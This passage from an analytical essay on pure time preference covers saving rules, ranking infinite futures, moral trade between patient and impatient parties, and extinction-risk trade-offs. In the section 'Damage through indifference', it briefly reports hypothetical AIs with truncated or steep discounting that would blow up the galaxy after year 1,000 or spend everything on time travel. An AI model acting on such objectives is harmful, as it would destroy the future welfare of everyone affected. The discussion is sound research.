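If δ is zero, this is 1/η, and setting η at 1.5 gives Arrow's figure of two-thirds. With a return of 5%, the required shares are:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.5 | 67% | 65% | 53% | 27% |
| η = 2 | 50% | 49% | 40% | 20% |
| η = 3 | 33% | 33% | 27% | 13% |

A pure rate of 0.1% hardly reduces the burden of saving, although it gives welfare in the year one million almost no weight. A much higher rate reduces the burden, but so does a higher η. Raising η from 1.5 to 3 lowers the required saving exactly as much as raising δ from zero to 2.5%. People who think saving two-thirds is excessive can therefore conclude that extra consumption is worth less to the rich than they had assumed, without discounting anyone's welfare. A linear valuer doesn't have this option because its η is zero, so it should save everything as long as r exceeds δ.

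Parfit instead replied that if such sacrifices are too great, this shows that nobody has a duty to make them, not that later benefits are worth less. We would say the same if the beneficiaries were alive today. Beard and Kaczmarek defend Arrow similarly, reading him as objecting that it is unfair to impose great burdens on a few people so that many others can each gain a little.

Limiting how much a party will sacrifice for the future doesn't limit how far into the future its wants extend. A party that will give up at most a tenth of its income may still want the most distant stars that this tenth can buy. Arrow's example does call for more than a temporary discount, because the investment pays forever and the total gain would still be infinite if the weight on later welfare levelled off at 1/500. If the investment paid for only a billion years, the total gain would be finite even with no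 discounting. But it might still be enormous, and Parfit's reply would still apply.

### Ranking futures that never end

Without discounting, the total welfare of an endless future may not be finite. A future with one unit of welfare every year and one with two units every year both add up to infinity, although the second is plainly better. Ramsey avoided this by assuming a highest attainable level of welfare, which he called bliss, and adding up how far each year falls short of it.

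Later economists proposed that one future is better than another if, from some year onwards, its running total of welfare is always higher. This ranks a future with two units of welfare a year above a future with one, but it can't rank two futures whose totals keep overtaking each other.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that this difficulty has no complete solution. He considered rankings of all endless futures, and showed that none of them can satisfy these three conditions together:

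- If one generation is better off and nobody is worse off, the future is better.
- Swapping the welfare levels of a finite number of generations makes no difference.
- Very small changes in everyone's welfare don't cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

An example shows the conflict. Suppose the first generation has zero welfare, and later generations come in groups of one, two, three and so on. The members of a group of n have welfare levels of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Now suppose the levels are rearranged so that the first generation gets the 1 from one large group and each generation in that group drops by 1/n, leaving the lowest with zero. By the second condition, the result is exactly as good as the original. The larger the group, the smaller the drop, so these equally good futures come ever closer to one in which the first generation gains a whole unit and no other generation loses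 anything. That future must be exactly as good as the original by the third condition, but better by the first.

Discounting avoids the contradiction by dropping the second condition. Koopmans had already shown in 1960 that some plausible requirements for ranking endless futures lead to impatience. One of them, stationarity, requires that if two futures have the same first year, deleting that year and moving everything else one year earlier doesn't change which future is better. Together with continuity and a strong assumption that different years contribute independently to a future's value, stationarity leads to discounted utilitarianism with a constant rate.

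Koopmans's result is therefore the only one of these arguments that produces a constant rate lasting forever, but it doesn't determine how high that rate is. A rate of 10⁻¹⁵ a year satisfies his requirements as well as 1% does, and under cubic growth it would put 99% of the value within about 10¹⁶ years. A party with a rate that low would be willing to wait for every star it could reach.

Another option is to keep impartiality and give up a different condition. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings exist which satisfy Diamond's first two conditions but not the third, although mathematicians have since shown that nobody can write one down explicitly. One could instead accept that some endless futures can't be ranked against each other. That seems better than ignoring nearly everyone who will ever live, and most practical decisions don't involve futures that keep overtaking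 each other forever.

### What the public says

In 1994, the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney published the results of surveys that asked 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years.

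Shane Frederick found in 2003 that the apparent rate depends heavily on the question. In one version, he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which is only 3.24 later lives for each present one. Other versions suggested no discounting at all. The last column gives the constant yearly rate that each answer would imply if nothing but date mattered:

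| Survey | Choice | Result | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | Lives in 25 years equal to one now | 6 (median) | 7.2% |
| Cropper and colleagues | Lives in 100 years equal to one now | 45 (median) | 3.8% |
| Frederick | Lives in 100 years equal to 100 this year | 324 (median) | 1.2% |
| Frederick | 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years | 54% chose the first | At least 0.8% |
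| Frederick | A death from pollution next year or in 100 years | 64% said equally bad | Zero |
| Frederick | 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations | 80% chose the second | None needed |

Caney cites the last two results as evidence that people don't favour discounting as strongly as others assume. Lloyd replies that neither counts against his view. A person can think two deaths are equally bad but that we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, just as a parent can think two children's deaths would be equally bad and still save their own child first. In the last question, nearness also conflicts with equality between generations, so the result shows at most that equality mattered more to people in that case.

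Lloyd concludes that Frederick's results, on balance, support discounting. He makes a good point about the two questions that Caney cites, but the other answers are also hard to interpret. Frederick warned that asking people to compare present and future lives may itself suggest to them that they ought to discount. Respondents may also doubt that a programme will save anyone in 100 years, in which case they would be discounting for risk.

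A century is also too short to show whether the weight people give to later lives levels off. The median answer for year 100 in Cropper and colleagues' survey is equally consistent with a weight that keeps falling at 3.8% a year and with one that falls to 1/45 and then stays there. By year 1,000, those two weights would differ by a factor of more than 700 trillion.

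## How patient and impatient parties could divide resources

People who disagree about discounting can divide future resources without first resolving their disagreement. Suppose one group discounts welfare at 2% a year and another at 0.01%, and that a unit of resources produces the same welfare at any date. The impatient group would give up as many as 22,000 units in year 500 for one more unit today. The patient group would give up a unit today for more than 1.05 units in year 500. At any exchange rate between those two, both groups gain by their own values, because each gives up resources at the date it values relatively less than the other group does.

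Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, lists pure time preference among a few reasons for trade that should last even in a technologically mature society. One group might want tradeable goods soon, perhaps to benefit people now alive, while another doesn't mind when it gets them. The other reasons are differences over which natural resources people want, where they want them, and how much unavoidable risk they will accept. They think trade based on different forecasts may shrink because superintelligent advisers would bring investors' expectations closer together. But better forecasts would not make someone who discounts at 2% a year agree with someone who discounts at 0.01% about how much a life in year 500 matters.

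If the two parties' rates come from their moral views, their exchange is a moral trade. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines this as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, a vegetarian starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return a friend who cares about poverty stops eating meat. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed their moral views.

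### A worked example with two parties

The following calculation is this report's own. Two parties each own half of every year's resources, forever. Nobody can store resources from one year to the next, but today the parties can buy and sell claims on any future year's resources. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling a party's resources in a given year adds the same amount of welfare however much it started with. The impatient party has a pure time preference rate of 2%, and the patient party has a rate of 0.01%.

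Let p(t) be today's price for a claim on one unit in year t. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit in year t is worth D(t)/c(t) to a party that already has c(t) units. Each party keeps buying and selling until the last dollar it spends on any year brings the same discounted value. D(t)/c(t) must therefore be proportional to p(t), which means that the party's spending on year t, p(t) · c(t), is proportional to D(t). A party with total wealth w spends

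w · δe^(−δt)

on year t, because these amounts add up to w over all years.

The two parties are equally wealthy, since they own the same things. Each gets a share of a year's resources equal to its share of the spending on that year, so the impatient party's share is

0.02e^(−0.02t) / (0.02e^(−0.02t) + 0.0001e^(−0.0001t))

If the amount of resources is the same every year, prices and shares come out as follows:

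| Year | Impatient party's share | Price of a claim on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 1 |
| 100 | 96.5% | 0.14 |
| 200 | 78.9% | 0.023 |
| 266 | 50% | 0.0097 |
| 300 | 33.8% | 0.0073 |
| 500 | 0.9% | 0.0048 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0045 |

The shares cross when 0.02e^(−0.02t) equals 0.0001e^(−0.0001t), at t = ln(200)/0.0199, or about year 266. At market prices, the first 266 years are worth 51% of the total. The parties are in effect swapping those years for all the later ones.

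We can measure how well each party does by its own values by averaging the logarithm of its share, weighting each year by δe^(−δt) with its own discount rate δ, and finding the constant share with the same logarithm. The average is −0.031 for the impatient party, which makes the trade as good for it as owning about 97% of every year's resources. For the patient party, the average is −0.078, equivalent to about 92.5%. Each started with 50%. The two figures add up to far more than 100% because the parties weight the years differently. Years 0 to 266 contain 99.5% of the discount weight for the impatient party and less than 3% for the patient one.

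These results don't depend on how many resources there are. If the total grows with the cube of time as a civilisation spreads out from the Sun, the price of each unit falls, but the parties still spend the same amounts on each year's resources and so divide them in the same proportions. By the year one million, the impatient party has sold so much of its claim that its share is about 10⁻⁸⁶⁴⁰, which is less than one atom of the galaxy.

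Logarithmic utility simplifies the arithmetic, but the pattern also holds for other utility functions. For these, *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) shows that under an efficient sharing rule, a more patient person's consumption grows faster than a less patient person's. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) computes consumption over 100 periods for four households with different rates of time preference. The more patient a household is, the more of its consumption comes late. The model also includes wages, capital and debt, and its results are less regular. In one version, the least patient household's consumption starts high and falls rapidly, but rises again after period 50.

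### How the gains depend on ownership and bargaining

Equal ownership isn't essential. If the patient party owns only 1% of every year's resources, it can still buy most of the far future, since the other 99% belongs to a party that will sell year 1,000 for very little:

| Patient party owns | Patient party does as well as with | Impatient party does as well as with | Impatient party's share falls to half in |
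|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 99.9% | Year 497 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 97% | Year 266 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 39% | Year 35 |

A small party gains the most from trade, whether it is patient or impatient, because prices stay close to what the large party thinks each date is worth. An impatient minority gains less than a patient one because it has to compete for early resources with an owner who is nearly indifferent between dates and therefore charges almost full price for them.

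Forethought raises this possibility when discussing whether patient values will dominate through saving. Growth by saving takes a long time, and the most important decisions may be made before it has had much effect. Trade could give non-discounting views more of the future much faster. In the 1% case above, the patient party acquires nearly all of the distant future as soon as the contracts are signed.

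Those prices assume that neither side can hold out for a better deal, which is doubtful if there are only two parties. Ord plots every possible arrangement on a graph according to how good it is on each party's moral view. One point is the default, which is what happens if they don't trade. Neither party will accept anything it considers worse than that. Of the remaining options, the sensible ones are Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. There are usually many of these, and which one the parties choose depends on how they negotiate.

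In the two-party example, the parties have a lot to negotiate about. If the patient party captured all the gains, it would be as well off as if it owned 99% of all the resources. The impatient party would hold a majority for only about 61 years and be no better off than with its original 50%. If the impatient party captured all the gains, it would keep its majority until about year 840 and be as well off as if it owned 99.9999%.

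The second of those bargains is much worse for the patient party than the market's, but under all three the patient party has practically everything by year 2,000. The parties are bargaining over the first few centuries, and a patient party that insisted on good terms could lose some of that time to negotiation.

### Linear valuers and the handover date

With logarithmic utility, both parties want at least some resources in every year, because a party's welfare falls without limit as its resources approach zero. From about year 156 to year 377, each party holds at least a tenth of each year's resources. Parties with linear utility have no reason to share the resources of a given year.

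Suppose the patient party holds resources in year 100 and the impatient party holds resources in year 200. The impatient party would trade up to 7.4 units in year 200 for one unit in year 100, and the patient party would accept any offer of at least 1.01, so both can gain by trading. The same is true whenever the patient party holds resources at one date and the impatient party holds resources at a later one. They run out of such trades only when the impatient party owns everything up to some date and the patient party owns everything after it.

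The handover date T depends on what each side can afford. If both start with half of a constant yearly flow, market prices fall at the impatient party's rate before T and at the patient party's rate afterwards. The two periods must cost the same, so

(1 − e^(−δ₁T))/δ₁ = e^(−δ₁T)/δ₂

where δ₁ is the impatient party's rate and δ₂ the patient party's. This gives T = ln(1 + δ₁/δ₂)/δ₁. With rates of 2% and 0.01%, the handover comes in year 265, almost exactly when the logarithmic parties' shares cross. The impatient party gets 99.5% of the value it could have had by owning everything forever, and the patient party gets 97.4%.

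Here is how an impatient linear valuer with a 2% rate and its partner would fare, for partners with different rates:

| Partner's pure rate | Handover | Value to impatient party | Value to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | Year 36 | 51% | 51% |
| 1% | Year 55 | 67% | 58% |
| 0.1% | Year 152 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.01% | Year 265 | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 0.001% | Year 380 | 99.95% | 99.6% |

The percentages depend only on the ratio between the two rates. Linear valuers who discount at 1% and 2% gain fairly little from each other, and so does a pair that discounts at a millionth of those rates.

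Two linear valuers with the same rate gain nothing by trading resources at one date for resources at another, because any exchange that benefits one is a loss for the other. Forethought's essay raises a similar doubt about parties that don't discount and always want more. They could gain from each other only through what the essay calls hybrid goods, which are uses of the same resources that both value highly. For example, someone who cares about bliss and someone who cares about wisdom might agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. But if each party's best use of a galaxy is very specific, a compromise probably achieves little more than dividing the galaxies between them would. Similarly, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even if both think worship matters most.

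A patient linear valuer should therefore prefer impatient rivals. It ends up with about half of what it wants against an equally patient rival of equal power, but it can get nearly all of it against one that discounts at 2%.

Expansion increases the gains further. If resources grow with the cube of time, the far future contains so much more that the patient party can wait longer for it. With rates of 2% and 0.01%, the handover moves to about year 1,065. The impatient party then misses about a millionth of the value it could have had, and the patient party misses about five millionths.

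A handover also suits parties that refuse other compromises. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an agent who values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather toss a coin for everything than accept a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but warns that they may not want to compromise. They would still agree to divide resources by date if their discount rates differed enough. Suppose two of them had rates of 2% and 0.01% and a constant yearly flow of resources to divide. If the impatient agent received everything until year 265 and the patient agent received everything afterwards, the impatient agent would get 99.5% of its maximum value and the patient agent 97.4%. The coin toss would give each an expected 50%.

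### Dividing by place instead of date

A handover requires the impatient party to leave everything it has occupied, including the solar system, on an agreed date. Its later members may not want to leave if they discount from their own present. The parties could avoid this problem by drawing a boundary in space instead.

The parties could divide resources by distance instead of date, because nobody can use a distant star early. With light-speed ships and the evenly spaced stars assumed earlier, a linear valuer with a 2% rate gets 99% of the value of expansion from stars within 420 light-years. If it received only the stars within 1,000 light-years, it would lose less than a millionth of that value.

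The region inside that boundary contains about 17 million stars, less than 0.02% of the 100 billion or more in the Milky Way. A party with no pure time preference would lose almost nothing by giving them up. A party with a pure time preference of 0.01% a year would value nearby stars more than distant ones, but it would still lose well under 1% of the galaxy's value by giving up this region forever.

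Forethought's essay describes a similar split, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. Both groups end up with a future close to the best they could imagine. The first group is easily satisfied, whereas no quantity of resources would satisfy an impatient linear valuer, which accepts a small region because the rest arrives too late to be worth much to it.

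Dividing resources by place leaves the impatient party's descendants with somewhere to live, so nobody has to force them out in year 1,065. The patient party still needs launch sites and safe passage through the inner region, and it has to build its first ships from resources that the impatient party values highly. But Sandberg and colleagues concluded that one solar system's resources are enough to send probes to much of the visible universe. If they are right, the patient party needs very little of the inner region's resources.

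### What waiting costs a patient party

A party that discounts at an annual rate of δ loses that proportion of its value with each year of delay, but a party with a rate of zero loses only what physically disappears in the meantime. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that loss for the largest possible project, settling every galaxy reachable from Earth.

There are about 20 billion such galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries roughly three of them out of reach every year, or about one in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain. These proportions are much the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of light speed, but they depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion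 of space keeps accelerating.

Here is what a delay of 1,000 years costs parties with different rates:

| Pure rate per year | Value lost by waiting 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| Zero | 0.00002%, or about 3,000 galaxies |

Three thousand galaxies is an enormous loss in absolute terms. But if the patient party began with a claim on half of everything, it would gain the other half, about ten billion galaxies, by waiting.

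Receding galaxies account for most of the loss only for a party whose pure time preference rate is below about 0.00000002% a year. The patient party in the worked example has a rate 500,000 times higher. It isn't interested in most of Ord's galaxies, because reaching half of them would take 30 billion years even at light speed.

Stars also burn while the patient party waits, so it loses some of their energy. Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their whole lives, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of the matter's mass as energy. If a later civilisation can use methods like that, the starlight an impatient party uses in the first thousand years is a trivial part of the total. If starlight is the only usable energy, the loss is still small, because most stars will shine for billions of years.

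Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years to a utilitarian who doesn't discount. Ord's figures suggest about 50 million years, the time it takes for 1% of the reachable universe to become unreachable. On Bostrom's figure, a delay of 1,000 years is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by at least one in a million, or one in five million on Ord's.

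A perfectly patient party should therefore be willing to give up the first millennium for fairly little in return. If refusing to bargain carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a war that ended civilisation, the bargain would be worth making for that reason alone. But if the impatient party would run an extra one-in-a-million risk of ending civilisation while it was in charge, the patient party would lose as much from that risk as from the whole delay.

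Bostrom's ratio doesn't apply to a party that is only fairly patient. A party that discounts the future at 0.01% a year would accept a delay of about 100 years to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, while a party that discounts at 2% would accept about six months. The two parties in the worked example would therefore disagree about how much time to spend on safety, even if they agreed on every fact about the danger.

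### What the example takes for granted

In the example, each party owns half of every future year, and everybody respects their ownership. In reality, nobody owns the year one million in this way, so an impatient party may find it hard to show that it has anything to sell. The deal depends on what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which means trusting that the other side would have acted differently without the deal. The vegetarian in his example needs to believe that her friend wasn't about to give up meat anyway. Likewise, a patient buyer might ask why it should pay for a star near the centre of the galaxy if the seller would never have gone there.

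The impatient party's best answer, as the seller, is that its descendants would have gone to the star, or that it could have claimed the star just to sell it. Otherwise, the patient party gets the distant stars for nothing by default, and the impatient party has no bargaining power to buy the early years. Tomasik thinks that compromises unavoidably reflect power, and that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning a fight. On that basis, a party that controls the launch sites today has a lot to sell, even if it cares little about the galactic centre.

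The example also needs contracts that hold for centuries. Ord notes that parties to a continuing deal can check on each other and withdraw if the other side stops cooperating, or put money in escrow that they forfeit if they cheat. Neither works well when one side receives its whole benefit first. A party that discounts at 2% would value getting its escrow deposit back in year 265 at about 0.5% of the same sum today. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, which would solve the problem if true.

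Distance makes cheating harder to detect. The Virgo Supercluster is about 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge to its centre takes 55 million years. Tomasik doubts that anybody could verify what the inhabitants of a distant galaxy were doing, or even what had happened to any inspectors sent there. He suggests that the parties agree on how to divide resources before the first probes leave. They could give each side a separate region, or agree on a single mixed payload for every probe, so that no one gains by grabbing extra territory. He also suggests keeping every faction in every galaxy, where they could watch one another. Any of these plans would require the settlers to keep their original goals for a very long time, which he considers difficult.

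The gains from trade in the example depend on resources arriving as a yearly flow that nobody can move from one date to another. If the two parties instead each owned half of a stockpile of fuel that kept perfectly, the impatient party could burn its half in the first few centuries and the patient party could save its own. Trading dates would gain them nothing, because each would already be using its fuel when it preferred. The matter in the solar system is more like the stockpile, while distant stars are more like the flow, because even an impatient party can't reach them sooner than the speed of light allows.

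If the parties share a stockpile, the impatient party's early use reduces what is left. The same applies if it damages the stars and planets that it will later hand over. A linear valuer with a 2% rate that must leave in year 265 would destroy a resource that could produce 100 units of welfare a year forever afterwards to gain a single unit on its last day, because it would receive none of the later welfare. A handover contract would have to specify the condition of the resources as well as the date.

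## What impatient parties can cost the far future

A linear valuer with a 2% pure rate needs less than 0.02% of the Milky Way's stars to get practically everything it wants. But it may be able to demand much more than that in return for leaving the other stars alone, and if nobody meets its demand, the damage it does could be greater still.

### Spending the starting capital

Anyone building the first starships would use the resources of the next few centuries. An impatient party wants to consume early, so it might use up the capital that expansion depends on. Whether it does depends on the return on investment, r.

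*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives the Ramsey rule as the share of its capital that a party should spend each year:

(rη − r + δ)/η

If η is 1, this share is simply δ, so capital grows at r − δ. At a return of 3%, here is what becomes of 100 units of capital:

| Pure rate | Growth of capital per year | Capital after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 198 million |
| 1% | 2% | 2.2 million |
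| 3% | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | −2% | 0.0045 |

The party with a 1% pure rate ends up with a ninetieth of the capital the 0.1% party has, but its capital still grows 22,000-fold. Only a party whose pure rate δ exceeds the return r depletes its capital. A linear valuer saves everything while r is above δ and consumes everything as fast as it can once r falls below δ.

Returns on investment could stay high for a long time, because we use so little of the Sun's output. Even a party with a 5% rate of pure time preference might therefore build a lot of industry before consuming much.

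An impatient party might keep settling new stars long after its founders would have lost interest. Suppose the people around one star can send a ship to an unused star five light-years away, at a tenth of light speed. The new star starts producing in 50 years, so if they discount the future at an annual rate δ, it is worth e^(−50δ)/δ years of a star's current output. That comes to 61 years at a 1% rate, 7.4 at 3% and 0.07 at 10%. If the ship takes one year of the old star's output to build and launch, parties with the two lower rates will send it and the third won't. The settlers at each new star then face the same choice. A party with a 1% rate could cross the whole galaxy in steps that each seem worthwhile at the time, although its founders valued the far side at almost nothing.

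Even if an impatient party consumes nearly all of the starting capital, a patient party loses surprisingly little. If 99% is gone and the rest grows at 3% a year, recovery takes about 154 years. Ord estimates that roughly three galaxies become unreachable each year, so the delay would put about 460 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. The patient party loses everything only if the remaining capital is too little ever to build a starship. It should therefore care much more about protecting a small reserve than about how much everyone else consumes.

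### How much extinction risk impatience justifies

Extinction leaves no reserve to recover from. If welfare stays constant, a party with pure rate δ values the whole future at 1/δ present years, which is 100 years at 1%. A benefit worth one present year is then worth up to a 1% chance of immediate extinction. Here is the highest risk that parties with different rates would accept for that benefit:

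| Party | Value of the future in present years | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 3% | 33 | 3% |
| δ = 1% | 100 | 1% |
| δ = 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Counts a billion years equally | 1 billion | One in a billion |

The 1% party would also take the gamble repeatedly. If each year's welfare were doubled in exchange for a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the party would value the future at 2/(0.01 + 0.01), or 100 present years, the same as without the gamble. If the offer were even slightly better, it would accept every year. Humanity would then have a 37% chance of surviving the first century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a millennium.

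Constant welfare is a pessimistic assumption, and a party that expects to expand has more to lose. For a linear valuer with a 1% rate that already uses the Sun's entire output, light-speed expansion is worth about 100,000 Suns. Its future is worth about ten million present years, so it would accept only a one-in-ten-million risk of losing it for a benefit of one year. At a hundredth of light speed, expansion adds so little that the largest risk it would accept goes back to about 1%.

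Some choices speed up progress but also bring humanity's end closer. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers an invention that inevitably leads to human extinction soon after it is discovered. Speeding up all progress by a year brings that discovery, and the extinction that follows, a year closer. Suppose welfare would otherwise rise each year by 1% of its present level until humanity ended in year 1,000. Somebody who counts every year equally loses one present year, because history runs the same course but skips its first year. A party that discounts the future at 1% a year gains about one present year. It values the whole future at 200 present years, so it gains about two by getting that future a year sooner and loses one by skipping the first year.

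### The Paradox of Doom

The patient party's limit is one in a billion only if humanity would otherwise last a billion years. If extinction risk were 0.1% a year forever, even someone with no pure time preference would expect humanity to last only 1,000 more years, and would accept up to a 0.1% risk of extinction for a benefit of one year.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that believing extinction is more likely makes it harder to prevent. In their model, people face a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M that everyone dies together. A purely selfish person weights each later year by (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks matter equally. For someone who cares about their descendants, births can offset individual deaths. If the population stays constant, only (1 − M) remains, because having children doesn't protect against extinction. People who come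 to believe in a higher M therefore discount the future more, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that this gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

They deliberately leave out every other source of discounting, including pure time preference. Putting it back changes the result. With constant welfare, the future is worth 1/(M + δ) present years, and permanently halving the extinction risk adds this many:

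| Yearly extinction risk | Gain from halving it, δ = 0 | Gain from halving it, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.6 |

The paradox holds for the perfectly patient party, which gains less from halving a larger risk. For a party with a 1% pure rate, the gain rises with the risk M until M reaches about 1.4% a year, and then falls. The two parties disagree most when the risk is small. At 10% a year, they would give up fairly similar amounts to halve it.

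As their one exception, Growiec and Prettner allow that people may support a measure they believe will lower the risk, since their discount rate would then fall too. This exception covers nearly all genuine prevention. Their argument works better for temporary protection. Removing one percentage point from this year's risk is worth ten years to a patient party that faces a 0.1% risk each year afterwards, but only about five weeks to one that faces 10%.

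The assumption of a constant risk also matters. If the risk were 0.1% a year for one century and then disappeared, humanity would have about a 90% chance of reaching a safe period that might last a billion years. A patient party would then have strong reason to reduce the risk during that century, while a party with a 1% rate would still value the whole future at less than 100 present years.

### Clancy's estimates for faster science

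Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quantifies a choice of this kind. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a "time of perils" in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He compares ordinary progress with a one-year pause in science that delays the danger by a year.

His estimates of extinction risk come from a forecasting tournament that included both experts on the risks and superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions. The forecasts imply very different yearly risks during the time of perils. Clancy calculates how much the future must be worth, in years of the whole world's present welfare, before a pause becomes the better choice:

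| Forecasters | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Domain experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |

The lower figure in each row comes from his more realistic model of health. Under that model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present welfare using the superforecasters' estimates, and about eight days using the experts'. The experts also expect more deaths from pandemics that humanity survives.

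Clancy then calculates the discount rates that would give the future those lower values, assuming a constant population and incomes that grow by 1% a year. They are 0.05% for the superforecasters' estimate and 1.4% for the experts'. (The discount factor he prints beside 1.4% implies about 0.5%, but his formula gives 1.4%.) The median pure rate among economists in the survey by Drupp and colleagues is 0.5%. Someone who discounts at that rate would continue with science if the superforecasters are right and pause it if the experts are.

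These rates are only a rough guide to the effect of pure time preference. Clancy discounts because the distant future is hard to predict and humanity may not survive that long. He sees few ethical reasons to give later people less weight. A party with a high pure rate would also discount the benefits of science, most of which arrive after a long delay.

For a patient party, the possibility of settling other stars could completely change whether faster science is worth the extinction risk. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion times as many people living for billions of years is worth at least a million years of present welfare. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should worry about extinction risks far smaller than the superforecasters' estimate, but Clancy hesitates to let such extrapolations decide policy. He thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be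 right, and puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%.

He would rather pursue faster science and safety separately, which may suit both kinds of party. In his model, a program that sped up science by a year would not raise the overall extinction risk if it also cut the yearly risk by about 2%. The time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so a 2% cut offsets one extra year of danger. But he estimates that a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%, so the safety work would need to be unusually effective.

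### Choices that don't depend on the discount rate

Patient and impatient parties can still agree about many gambles with extinction. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord considers other ways our actions could change the course of history, such as speeding up progress or improving the values that guide us. His summary in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters* describes humanity's path as a curve showing the value of each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the future, and the area between two curves is the value of moving from one to the other. A discounter multiplies the curve's height at each date by D(t) before measuring the area.

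This framework makes it easy to compare extinction risk with a permanent improvement. A probability q of immediate extinction lowers expected welfare at every date by the proportion q. A permanent improvement raises it at every date by some proportion g. A choice that brings both changes the value of the future to

(1 − q)(1 + g) ∫ D(t) · W(t) dt

The chance of survival and the improvement in people's lives are the same at every date, so the discount function doesn't affect whether the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose a new technology would make everybody's life 0.5% better forever but carries a 1% chance of immediate extinction. Multiplying 0.99 by 1.005 gives about 0.995, so a party with a 3% discount rate and a party with a rate of zero both expect to lose about 0.5% of what they value, and both should refuse. If the improvement were 2%, both should accept.

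This agreement requires the risk and the improvement to start at the same time, and the improvement to remain the same proportion of welfare forever. The parties must also expect the same future apart from this choice, count extinction as zero welfare, and care only about expected value. Total expected welfare must be finite, which it may not be for a party that doesn't discount an endless future.

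Patient and impatient parties can disagree about whether to accept an extinction risk when the benefit is temporary or delayed. With constant welfare, a 2% improvement that lasts only 50 years justifies a 1% extinction risk for parties with pure rates above about 1.4%. If the improvement lasts forever but starts in 100 years, it justifies the same risk only for parties with rates below about 0.7%. In the second case, the impatient party rejects the risk because it gives too little weight to benefits that start a century later.

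This also explains why the discount rate matters so much in Clancy's model. He estimates that a year of science raises later incomes enough to add about 0.125% to people's welfare. If that gain were permanent, proportional and no later than the danger, it would outweigh even the experts' extinction risk of 0.023% at any discount rate. But he assumes that past trends will break down at some point, after which faster science today will make no difference to welfare. Extinction would still destroy all the welfare after that point. So whether the benefits of science last matters at least as much as the discount rate.

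### Damage through indifference

An impatient party can do enormous damage without wanting to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against discount rates*, describes people who wanted to design an AI but couldn't make their mathematics work over an infinite future, so they planned to ignore everything after 1,000 years. He points out that the resulting AI would be willing to blow up the galaxy in year 1,001. A party with a constant discount rate of 1% a year is hardly safer. If welfare stays constant, that party values everything after year 1,001 at about 0.0045 years of present welfare, so it would accept the explosion in exchange for a benefit worth two days of present welfare.

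One commenter agreed that agents who care little about the future could do great damage to it if they had the power. Another replied that a machine with a 1,000-year horizon might still protect the galaxy if it aimed to give people what they want, since people in year 1,000 wouldn't want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode. The reply is reasonable for a machine that serves people's preferences, but it doesn't apply to one that only adds up discounted welfare. It also depends on people near the end of the horizon knowing about the explosion and caring what happens after it.

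Yudkowsky also reports Carl Shulman's argument that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend all its resources on time travel. If the discount function extends backwards in time, welfare a million years ago counts about 10²²²⁷⁶ times as much as welfare today, so even a minute chance of reaching it outweighs everything else. The AI could avoid this by discounting only the future. A commenter noted that a party that doesn't discount at all may have a similar problem, since it could spend everything on a tiny chance of escaping the universe before usable energy runs out.

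### Threats against the far future

An impatient party that understands what others care about could charge them for not destroying it. Take two linear valuers with pure rates of 2% and 0.01% who each own half of a constant yearly flow of resources. If they don't trade, each gets 50% of the value it could have had by owning everything. Now suppose the impatient party can make all resources useless after year 500, and commits to doing so unless the patient party gives it what it wants:

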